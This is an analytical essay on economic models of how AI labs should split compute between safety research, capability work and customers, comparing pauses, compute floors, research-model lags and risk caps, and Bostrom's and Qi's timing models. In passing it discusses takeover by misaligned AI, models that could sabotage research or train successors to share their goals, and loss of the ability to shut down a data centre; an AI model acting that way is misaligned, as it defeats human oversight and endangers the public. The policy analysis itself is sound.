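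How the model treats the period after completion can distort the whole comparison. In one variant, customers return to 45 percent of compute once the lab finishes, while an unfinished lab may give them as much as it likes. The best policy with one change of shares then cuts research to 2 percent halfway through, gives customers 93 percent and delays completion until month 27.6. Risk falls to 39 percent, but Gan rejects the gain as spurious. Delay appears beneficial only because the finished lab wastes half its compute, which leaves customers worse off than they were with the unfinished lab. A real lab might well continue research past this point, but the model caps capability at 1.

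With the shares held constant, the choice of source has only a small effect on the probability of catastrophe. If customers can't use the freed compute, the best constant policy cuts research to 40.7 percent, delays completion by 1.2 months and leaves a 54.8 percent probability of catastrophe. That probability is 57.7 percent when the compute comes entirely from the customers' share.

### Why safety spending comes early

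Changing the timing lowers the probability by more than twice as much. If the compute for safety still comes out of customer service but the lab can set a different safety share at each of twelve capability stages, the probability falls from 57.7 to 51.0 percent, and customers lose no more service in total.

Safety knowledge protects the lab from the time it is gained until the end of the takeoff period, so knowledge gained in the last month protects it against almost nothing. Customers also lose less when the lab spends compute on safety early. By month 18 the lab has eight times as much compute as at the start and its models are ten times as good, so a percentage point of its compute is worth about 8.6 times as much to customers, after discounting. In the baseline, a percentage point of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge on either date.

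"Early" here means at low capability, a stage that lasts for most of the 18 months. The best policy that changes the shares only once gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute until F reaches 0.3, then 5 percent. At full speed, the lab reaches 0.3 after about 12 months. The twelve-stage policy starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and lowers the share at every stage until it reaches the 5 percent minimum at F = 0.5, in month 15.

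So the lab cuts safety research to the minimum just before the three months in which most of the full-speed danger falls. This looks strange as practical advice, and it depends on the baseline assumption that safety knowledge never goes out of date, so that a technique developed on the weakest model works just as well on the strongest. If techniques lose some of their effect as models improve, early work is worth less and the late cut is harder to justify.

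The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when stronger AIs can help with alignment and each month is more valuable. Slowing down is a different policy from devoting more resources to safety, but there is still a disagreement about the value of late research. In Gan's equations, the optimal order could reverse only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff period. The tenfold rise he assumes for capability research would exceed that threshold if it also applied to safety research, but that alone would not guarantee a reversal.

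Economists who study growth and existential risk have found the opposite pattern. Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In Gan's account of both, society shifts resources towards safety as it becomes richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. A rich society then gains much less from a bit more consumption than from staying alive to enjoy what it has.

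The allocation model lacks that pattern because of three assumptions. First, losing a unit of discounted service counts the same no matter when customers lose it or how much they already receive. Second, the danger ends with the takeoff period, so late safety work protects little, whereas a society that faces danger indefinitely always has a future to protect. Third, safety learning depends on the share of compute it receives, so growth in total compute makes customers' compute more valuable without making safety research faster. If the compute-using part of safety research also grew with the square root of total compute, compute growth would have no net effect on timing. The early safety spending therefore suits a short emergency with a known end, but is poor evidence about how a society should time safety spending over generations.

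### What the fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on

The twelve-stage policy cuts the cumulative hazard by just under half in both cases, because Gan scales the hazard down but still assumes that a 12-month pause removes 63 percent of it. The lower case, where the risk drops from 25 to 14 percent, is therefore not a separate test. Under the same assumption, a starting risk of 10 percent falls to 5.3 percent, and one of 5 percent falls to 2.6 percent.

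He took the 25 percent from Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. He also cites surveys with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though he expects a probability conditional on a full-speed takeoff to be higher than an unconditional one. The lower case addresses the objection that 75 percent is too pessimistic, but it doesn't address doubts that safety research is this productive.

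The 51 percent risk under the best customer-funded policy depends heavily on the assumption that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. If it lasts 36 months and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the best such policy lowers the risk to 25 percent. Safety researchers then have twice as long to work, and σ hardly changes because Gan fits it to the same pause.

### What reverses the funding answer

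The 63.5 percent threshold is much less sensitive to these risk judgments. It stays the same whether full speed carries a 5 or a 90 percent probability, and falls only to about 61 percent when the takeoff period lasts 9 or 36 months. Other inputs move it so far that the better source of compute no longer depends on how much customers can use. Capability research is always the better source when the threshold is above the 95 percent that customers could receive after completion, and customers always are when it is below the share they had at full speed.

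| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on use of freed compute |
| Capability research starts at 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts at 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
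| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Service value rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Service value rises with compute to the power 0.75 | 42.9% | Customers |

A lab that spends a large share of its compute on research loses little time when it gives up one percentage point of that share, so it sacrifices little by slowing down. A lab whose pace is proportional to its compute loses more time. When most safety learning happens without dedicated compute, adding dedicated compute achieves little, but a delay gives all of the learning more time. Each additional point of compute taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so a stricter safety policy eventually has to take compute from capability research.

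The way customers value services has the largest effect, but the available evidence doesn't support the baseline's square root. If prices reflect the value of the last unit bought, a square root implies that a 1 percent price cut raises demand by 2 percent. Gan cites an estimate by Mert Demirer and colleagues (2025) of just over 1 percent for language models in the short run. That lower figure implies that extra service loses its value very quickly, which favours taking compute from capability research by a very large margin. Customers may respond more strongly over longer periods, as they find new uses for cheap AI, but no one has measured that response, so the square root remains an assumption made for convenience.

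The same evidence would weaken the case for early safety spending. If extra service loses value that fast, a percentage point of compute is worth little more to customers at the end of the takeoff period than at the start. The argument that knowledge gained early protects for longer would still hold.

### What labs actually spend

With an 11.5 percent service budget, taking compute from capability research involves the smaller loss in every case once research uses more than 64 percent of compute. The public estimates that Gan collects fall on both sides of that threshold. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025.

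Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, when the company filed for a stock market listing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, on serving paying customers. Gan treats the other 73 percent as an upper estimate of the share spent on research. Because this exceeds the 64 percent threshold, he concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. The same method gives 62 percent for 2025, just below the threshold.

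The 73 percent figure for 2026 includes the cost of serving people who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for free. The model counts them as customers because they value the service even though they don't pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use. Some of that is safety research. If its share is 6 percent, the proportion Anthropic reports for its research compute, then 62 percent remains, which is below the switching point of 64 percent. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate for free access is a maximum, or lower, because not all internal use is capability research. Gan accepts that a share below 64 percent can't be ruled out. The accounts suggest that Anthropic is close to the switching point but don't establish which side it is on.

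The 6 percent comes from metrics that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the share was about 12 percent for research that AI was driving. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on compute. Six percent of research compute is about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, so the model's starting share of 5 percent is realistic for this lab.

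A 5 percent share is far below what others have promised or demanded. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. With square-root returns, going from 5 percent to a third of compute would raise the rate of learning by about 80 percent.

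Labs also slow down for safety reasons, and the share of compute they devote to safety doesn't measure that delay. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. An auditor enforcing a fixed split would need records of how much compute went to each use, but Anthropic plans its total compute without assessing individual workloads. Its 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels. The auditor would also have to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research, because work that makes a model easier to control can also make it more capable.

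## Simulated rules for slowing development

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for slowing frontier labs, including a fixed split of compute. The last column of the table mostly follows Gan, who asks what a regulator would have to see in order to enforce each rule.

| Rule | Example setting | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
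| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each workload is for, and that labs publish the safety work |
| Research-model lag | Labs may use only models trained at least nine months ago for AI research | Which models do AI research, and when their training ended |
| Risk cap | Existential risk below 1% a month for each company | The hazard itself |

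The AI Futures Project would start with the pause and work down the table, choosing either the floors or the lag.

### Enforcing the four rules

A pause is the easiest rule to check, but labs could still stockpile training data for later and keep making existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap.

A lab could get around a compute floor by selling compute to an outside company that generates training data and sends it back. Under the proposal, labs would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Labs would also have to publish the research they do under the safety floor, so no one would need to judge what counts as safety research. A lab that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone and share the results with its rivals. However, labs may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish,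 which would make the safety research less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the floor to 25 percent if the published work improved safety without advancing capability much.

The lag requires auditors to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. It delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objects that capability would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to say when training ends.

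Under the risk cap, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The 1 percent figure comes from an example with three companies and a combined risk of 40 percent, which they would reach after 17 months at 1 percent a month each. If the cap stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, each company's risk would have to average about 0.6 percent a month to keep the same total. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1 percent is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

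All four rules depend on access that labs can currently refuse. Another reader points out that the only demonstrated example of employee-level access, which Anthropic gave to the AI evaluation organisation METR, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access if an audit threatened to constrain training, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of access. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. A third reader doubts that any existing statute allows this and expects a new one to take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, though Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

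### How the AI Futures Model simulates floors and lags

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts AI progress in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the length of coding task that AIs can complete and adjusting for changes in compute, labour and AI's own help with research. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it does all the research and improves itself. Better coding helps less and less as the lab runs short of compute for experiments.

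Floors slow this process by leaving a lab with less compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. Lags slow it without reducing compute, by making the lab rely on older AI researchers, which are worse at coding and have worse research taste.

The AI Futures Project simulated the floors starting when AI fully automates coding. It allowed for leakage from safety research into capability research, and took the baseline pace from the median settings of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Compared with the floors, the nine-month lag gave faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability. The faster progress is, the further a nine-month-old model is behind the frontier, so the lag has its largest effect if takeoff is fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule because they expect it to change little.

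The AI Futures Project objects that fixed compute shares add most of the extra time too early in the takeoff period. It values the help of stronger AIs late in the period and also thinks going too quickly is more dangerous then. Gan's equations show the same pattern. Floors that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research extend the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, but about ten of the twelve extra months come before the capability index reaches 0.3. With the floors, the upper half of the capability range takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9.

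These simulations rely on the least certain part of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

### When a risk ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A regulator that caps the hazard may also have to limit delay, because a rival could overtake. Gan studies both limits together in his paper on risk ceilings. He caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for all labs combined, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. He also allows no capability milestone to arrive more than 12 months late, so the takeoff period can last at most 30 months.

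Whether both promises can hold depends on safety productivity, which nobody knows. Gan expresses it as a fraction of the value he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. The regulator must choose a rule before learning the true value, so a guarantee has to hold at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Since each halving of hazard takes 0.69 units of safety knowledge, the lab needs

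ln(2.82 / 0.0492) = 4.05 units, or 5.8 halvings.

Moving all compute into safety research raises the rate of learning to only 2.74 times its usual level, because of diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, this gives 0.236 units a month, or one halving every 2.9 months. The lab therefore needs at least

4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The required 17.2 months fit within the 30 available, but halving productivity doubles the required time to 34 months, which is too long. The lowest productivity at which both promises could hold is 0.57 times the fitted value (17.2/30). Below that, the lab can't produce the knowledge in time under any pause, floor or reordering of research.

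This calculation is optimistic for the lab because it ignores the step hazard of reaching the final model and assumes the lab devotes all compute to safety for the whole period, which leaves none to develop that model. Productivity above 0.57 is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

### Learn, then replay

Gan then looks for a policy that does keep both promises. In "learn, then replay", the lab stops capability research at the start and gives all its compute to safety research for up to a year. It then follows the full-speed path, but reaches every milestone later by the length of the learning phase.

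Growing compute makes this possible. The lab's compute quadruples during a year of learning, so it can reproduce the original research effort with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In general, a lab that waits τ months needs a research share of

0.5 × 2^(−τ/6).

After a year, the developer can advance capability at the original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute and put the other 87.5 percent into safety research. Waiting at the start adds little danger, because the first model's hazard is only about 0.2 percent a month.

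The policy meets the ceiling and the deadline if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the learning year adds 1.96 units of safety knowledge and the replay adds 2.78. The total of 4.74 is just enough to bring the final model's state and step hazard down to the ceiling. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the fitted productivity, it's 2 percent.

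Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all service in the first two years but only 13 percent of the five-year total, because growing compute and better models make later services far more valuable. A real lab might not survive this, because without customers it would need another source of money for chips. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a rule that withholds less service would be enough. The lab would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year total and about half of the first two years' value, and the risk would be 8 percent.

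This policy needs 0.69, which is 21 percent above the minimum of 0.57 that any policy needs. Gan can't say whether some other policy would work between these values. Most of the gap is because the lower figure leaves out step hazard. Only about 3 percentage points come from the compute that the replay uses for capability research.

Slower growth in compute would widen the gap only slightly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. At 2.6-fold growth, the replay would need 19 percent of compute for capability research instead of 12.5 percent, and its contribution to the gap would be about 5 percent under Gan's formula.

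The policy is much more sensitive to how long safety knowledge lasts. If half of it stops working by the end of the takeoff period, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it fails in Gan's central case. A longer takeoff period makes the promises easier to keep, but customers lose more service. If full speed takes 36 months, the required productivity falls to 0.59 times the fitted value, while the five-year service loss rises to 43 percent.

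### Fixing compute or fixing risk

In Gan's baseline, floors, pauses and lags fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain, while a ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the dates uncertain. Economists study a similar choice in pollution policy, between a tax, which fixes the price of emissions, and a quota, which fixes their quantity.

Gan compares the two rules by simulating a lab that slows down just enough to meet the ceiling and moves the freed research compute into safety. He sets both rules to cause 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, then lowers the productivity. Each time, he rescales the hazard so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.

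| Safety productivity | Delay under floors | Risk under floors | Delay under ceiling | Risk under ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling can raise total risk because it limits the danger of each month but not the number of months. Even a lab that meets the deadline could spend all 30 months at the ceiling, bringing the total probability of catastrophe to 77 percent. A cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

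Whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk depends partly on the rescaling. If Gan leaves the hazard functions unchanged, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. The lab still misses the deadline by almost 33 months either way.

The floors do well in this comparison because they give safety research 25 percent of compute from the start. The simulated ceiling leaves that share at 5 percent until the hazard reaches the limit, after about 13 months at full speed. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with a 2 percent risk at the fitted productivity, compared with 65 percent for the ceiling as simulated here. If a regulator announced only the ceiling, the lab could choose either approach.

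The results are also relevant to the AI Futures Project's preference for late delay. For each row below, Gan changes one assumption about safety research or hazard, then adjusts the rules so that each rule again causes 12 months of delay.

| Assumption | Fall in risk: floors | Fall in risk: ceiling | Fall in risk: lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 63 | 65 | 19 |
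| Safety research speeds up as total compute grows | 71 | 74 | 36 |
| State hazard continues after the takeoff period | 64 | 52 | 30 |

The rules that delay late do much better when safety research improves during the takeoff period, as the AI Futures Project expects. Even then, the ceiling does only slightly better than the floors. In the baseline, a lag must be 21 months long to produce 12 months of delay, well beyond the proposed nine months.

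In the table, the timing of delay and the amount of safety research change together. Gan isolates timing by starting a 12-month pause on different dates while keeping the safety share the same. The pause works best when it starts immediately, even if safety research triples in productivity. Waiting until month 9 becomes best only if half of early safety knowledge also stops being useful by the end. The pause then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate one.

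If safety research has no effect, the floors raise the risk by 5 points and the lag raises it by 17, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 5 points, because the lab resumes with four times as much compute and passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which avoids more state hazard than the pause added. This benefit disappears if the pause begins after about month 13. It also depends on the assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. The AI Futures Project fears that compute left over from a long international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

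### Can anyone measure the monthly hazard?

A risk ceiling requires an estimate of the risk, and there is no established method for making one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds the risks of automated AI research plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. The AI Futures Project concedes that risk assessment is subjective, that companies would press assessors to find their AIs safe, and that a hostile government could use biased assessments to punish a company. It also notes that METR's existing risk report on frontier labs contains no numerical risk estimates, which a ceiling would require.

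Experience would correct the estimates slowly. If three companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance of a year without one is 70 percent, compared with 34 percent if the monthly chance is 3 percent each. Such a year would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one.

The AI Futures Project replies that the other rules limit the pace of progress, which is only a proxy for danger. A risk cap would let a lab advance when it had good evidence of safety, and would reward precautions that a compute share does not measure. The government would average estimates from several assessors, using the same weights for every company, to reduce the influence of any one assessor. Assessors could also forecast an early warning event, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's data centre, though the project admits that such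 thresholds are still somewhat vague. Because all this takes preparation, the project would begin with the simpler rules.

That is a good argument for developing risk assessment, but it doesn't show that assessors could tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk. Averaging their estimates would cancel their individual errors but not any error they share.

In Gan's model, misjudging the hazard affects the feasibility calculation less than misjudging the productivity of safety research. If the final hazard is twice what assessors think, the lab must halve it one more time, which raises the minimum learning time from 17 months to 20. If safety research is half as productive as they think, the minimum rises to 34 months, too long to meet the deadline. A regulator considering a ceiling therefore needs evidence about how much safety research reduces danger as well as estimates of the danger itself.

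IFP suggests a version of pacing that doesn't require a monthly probability. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Once a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its compute and staff from that work towards serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety research. Auditors would check for specific activities, but the government would still have to judge how dangerous each activity was.

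## Models of when to release a system and when to spend on safety

Whether a pause is worth the extra exposure depends on how much safety researchers learn from it. In hazard models like Gan's, a one-month pause pays, roughly, when

R × (1 − e^(−σ)) > h,

where R is the cumulative hazard still to come, σ is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, and h is the hazard of the month itself. The left side is the later hazard that the new knowledge removes.

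Suppose R is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and existing systems carry a hazard of 0.02 a month. The break-even productivity is then −ln(1 − 0.02/1.386), or about 0.0145 a month. Gan's fitted value of 0.086 is about six times as high. At that rate, a month's pause removes about 0.11 of later hazard and adds 0.02. If safety researchers learn nothing, the pause removes no later hazard and still adds 0.02, which would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.5 percent. A year's pause would raise it to 80 percent.

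Late in a takeoff period, less danger lies ahead and existing systems are more dangerous, so a pause must produce more learning to be worthwhile. With R = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the break-even productivity is 0.22, well above Gan's value.

How long to pause depends on the source of the monthly hazard. In Gan's models, safety research reduces the hazard from existing systems as well as later ones, so both sides of the inequality shrink together. If the first month of a pause is worthwhile, every further month is too, and only a deadline or the loss to customers can end the pause. If the hazard comes from war or disease, AI safety research doesn't change it, but the left side of the inequality keeps shrinking. In that case, with the numbers above and Gan's value for research productivity, pausing would stop being worthwhile after about 20 months.

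### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence under human control could cure ageing and most diseases. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The analysis is person-affecting, meaning that it covers only the interests of people who already exist.

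His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, which holds for any x below 97 percent. The limit falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

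The timing version lets the risk fall while people wait. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

Here m₀ is today's death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, p₀ is the risk of launching immediately and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the long lives of those who survive until then, if the launch succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule: wait until the risk falls to

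(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this threshold but not the threshold itself. In the table below, the delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which waiting ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
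| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Launching is optimal at a higher level of risk when safety improves more slowly, because further waiting does little to reduce the risk. Bostrom's table lists a delay of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. His formula gives 31 years, so the printed figure is probably an error.

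### How the answer changes with values

The best delay also depends on how people value long lives. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years if every year of life counts equally. Discounting future years at 3 percent raises it to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate aversion to risking one's life raises it to 8.4 years.

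Discounting matters much more when safety improves slowly. If safety improves by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay for a system with a 50 percent risk from zero to 29 years. Without discounting, the 1,400-year life expectancy that a successful release would bring is worth 35 times the 40 years people already expect. With discounting, it is worth only about 1.8 times as much, too little to justify an even chance of dying.

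Bostrom then separates finishing a system from releasing it, which Gan's models don't do. He assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. Risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. Over the first 1.3 years, risk falls by almost half.

In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI is five years away, launching it immediately would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years after building AGI, which leaves a risk of about 20 percent. If the planner could also bring AGI forward, the best plan would be to build it at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and accept a risk of 26 percent, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The higher risk is worth accepting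 because about 12 percent of the people alive today would otherwise die during the five-year wait.

The length of the pause depends largely on the assumed schedule. Many of the best pauses in his tables last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, ending exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, and no data support these dates.

If medicine cut death rates to 1 in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a pause. The best pause for a finished system with a 50 percent risk would then rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would be about 15 years.

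Another version adds safety tests. The planner initially considers seven values for the finished system's risk, ranging from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. The system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner launches early after a run of passes and keeps waiting after failures. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, testing leads the planner to launch two years sooner and accept slightly more risk.

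Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could move development to less cooperative countries or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to pause, since such a pause ends once a competitor catches up.

### Future generations and consent

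When future generations are included, the main drawback of delay becomes the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity, since ordinary deaths don't. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting should end when safety's proportional rate of improvement equals this background hazard. If the hazard were, for illustration, 0.1 percent a year, a 50 percent AI risk that falls by 10 percent a year would justify waiting about 38 years instead of 9.4, until the risk was below 1 percent.

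The person-affecting model also equates a 20 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of a fifth of humanity, because the expected loss to people alive today is the same. Anyone who cares about later generations would consider the first much worse, because only it could end the species.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's premises, arguing that Bostrom ignores many of the preferences of living people and the interests of the unborn. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a life of a thousand years. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He also doubts that a disclaimer will stop policymakers from reading Bostrom's paper as advice to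 hurry.

One reader points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Under the go/no-go formula, a gamble is indeed worth taking if it has more than about a 3 percent chance of success, when the prize is 1,400 years of life and the alternative is 40. Another reader says that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world's survival.

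In his replies under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He argues that people's concern for their children favours waiting, while concern for their parents favours haste. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has set aside. He thinks an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever makes it.

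Some readers defend Bostrom's focus on existing people, since most voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the opposing view to his own *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. The difference between 9 and 38 years in the illustration above comes entirely from this dispute about values, so better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle the dispute.

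### A game between two developers

Bostrom's planner has no competitors. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that each choose when to release. The preprint calls itself "preliminary and incomplete", and no journal has reviewed it. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s,

where r is now the discount rate, q is the model's quality, v is its value to customers and s is the firm's market share. Quality rises with development time, but by less and less. The first firm to release gets a share α of more than half, because customers and developers build around its product, and the second gets 1 − α. Releasing a poor model also harms the public, and the firms ignore this harm.

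In Qi's worked example, quality is 1 − e^(−γt) and harm is (1 − q)². The release dates below use invented values of γ = 1 and a 10 percent discount rate, and assume that a unit of harm hurts society as much as a unit of value benefits it.

| Who chooses | Release date | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who counts the harm | 2.6 years | 93% | 0.005 |
| A single firm with no rival | 2.4 years | 91% | 0.008 |
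| The first of two firms, α = 0.6 | 0.7 years | 51% | 0.24 |
| The first of two firms, α = 0.7 | 0.4 years | 32% | 0.46 |

A single firm releases almost as late as the planner, because it also gains from higher quality. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from the race between firms. Each firm would like to wait, but it would lose customers if the other released just before it. The first release therefore shifts earlier until releasing first with a poor product is worth no more than releasing second with a good one.

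Qi states that both firms release on that early date. This conflicts with an earlier result in the preprint, which rules out a shared early date because either firm could gain by releasing slightly sooner. In the example with α = 0.6, a firm would also earn more by following at 2.4 years (0.29) than by releasing at the same time as its rival (0.24). The equations make more sense if one firm releases early and the other follows.

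In the model, a minimum quality standard can produce the planner's release date. If the standard keeps both firms from releasing before 2.6 years, neither can gain by going first, and both release as soon as they meet it. A tax on the harm makes firms take it into account, but each still gains by releasing first. Voluntary commitments can work if each firm can see whether the other keeps them.

Qi also claims that mandatory waiting periods would make released models worse. Under this rule, a firm announces that its model is complete, stops improving it, and releases it after a fixed delay. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the length of the delay and so release a less developed model on the same date as before. That doesn't seem to follow from the stated payoffs. A delay that applies to all firms reduces the present value of leading and following by the same factor, so the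 best announcement date shouldn't change, and firms would release equally good models later. Quality might fall if firms had another reason to keep their original release date, such as a foreign rival not subject to the rule.

All of these results depend on the assumption that a better model is always safer. In Gan's models, capability is the source of the danger. More development time could then produce a more dangerous product. A minimum standard for overall quality would not prevent that, so a regulator would need to measure safety separately. Qi acknowledges a related problem in Europe, where a standard that officials can't define precisely may act as a delay instead of a test of quality.

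### Learning before use or through use

After the first release, society still has to decide how quickly to adopt a technology whose harms it doesn't fully know. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, and some of its adopters can't easily switch back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so they conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. But Joshua Gans finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that faster adoption can be better if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, because it reveals problems sooner.

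These models differ on whether the rate of learning depends on how many people use the technology. Suppose, as an invented example, that a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10 percent chance each month of giving a visible warning. If that monthly chance is the same however few people use the technology, a year without a warning lowers the probability of danger to about 7 percent, and slow adoption limits the damage without losing information. If the chance is instead proportional to use, adoption at a tenth of the full level cuts it to 1 percent a month. A year without a warning then lowers the probability of danger only to 18 percent, so slow adopters give up most of the benefits and learn very little.

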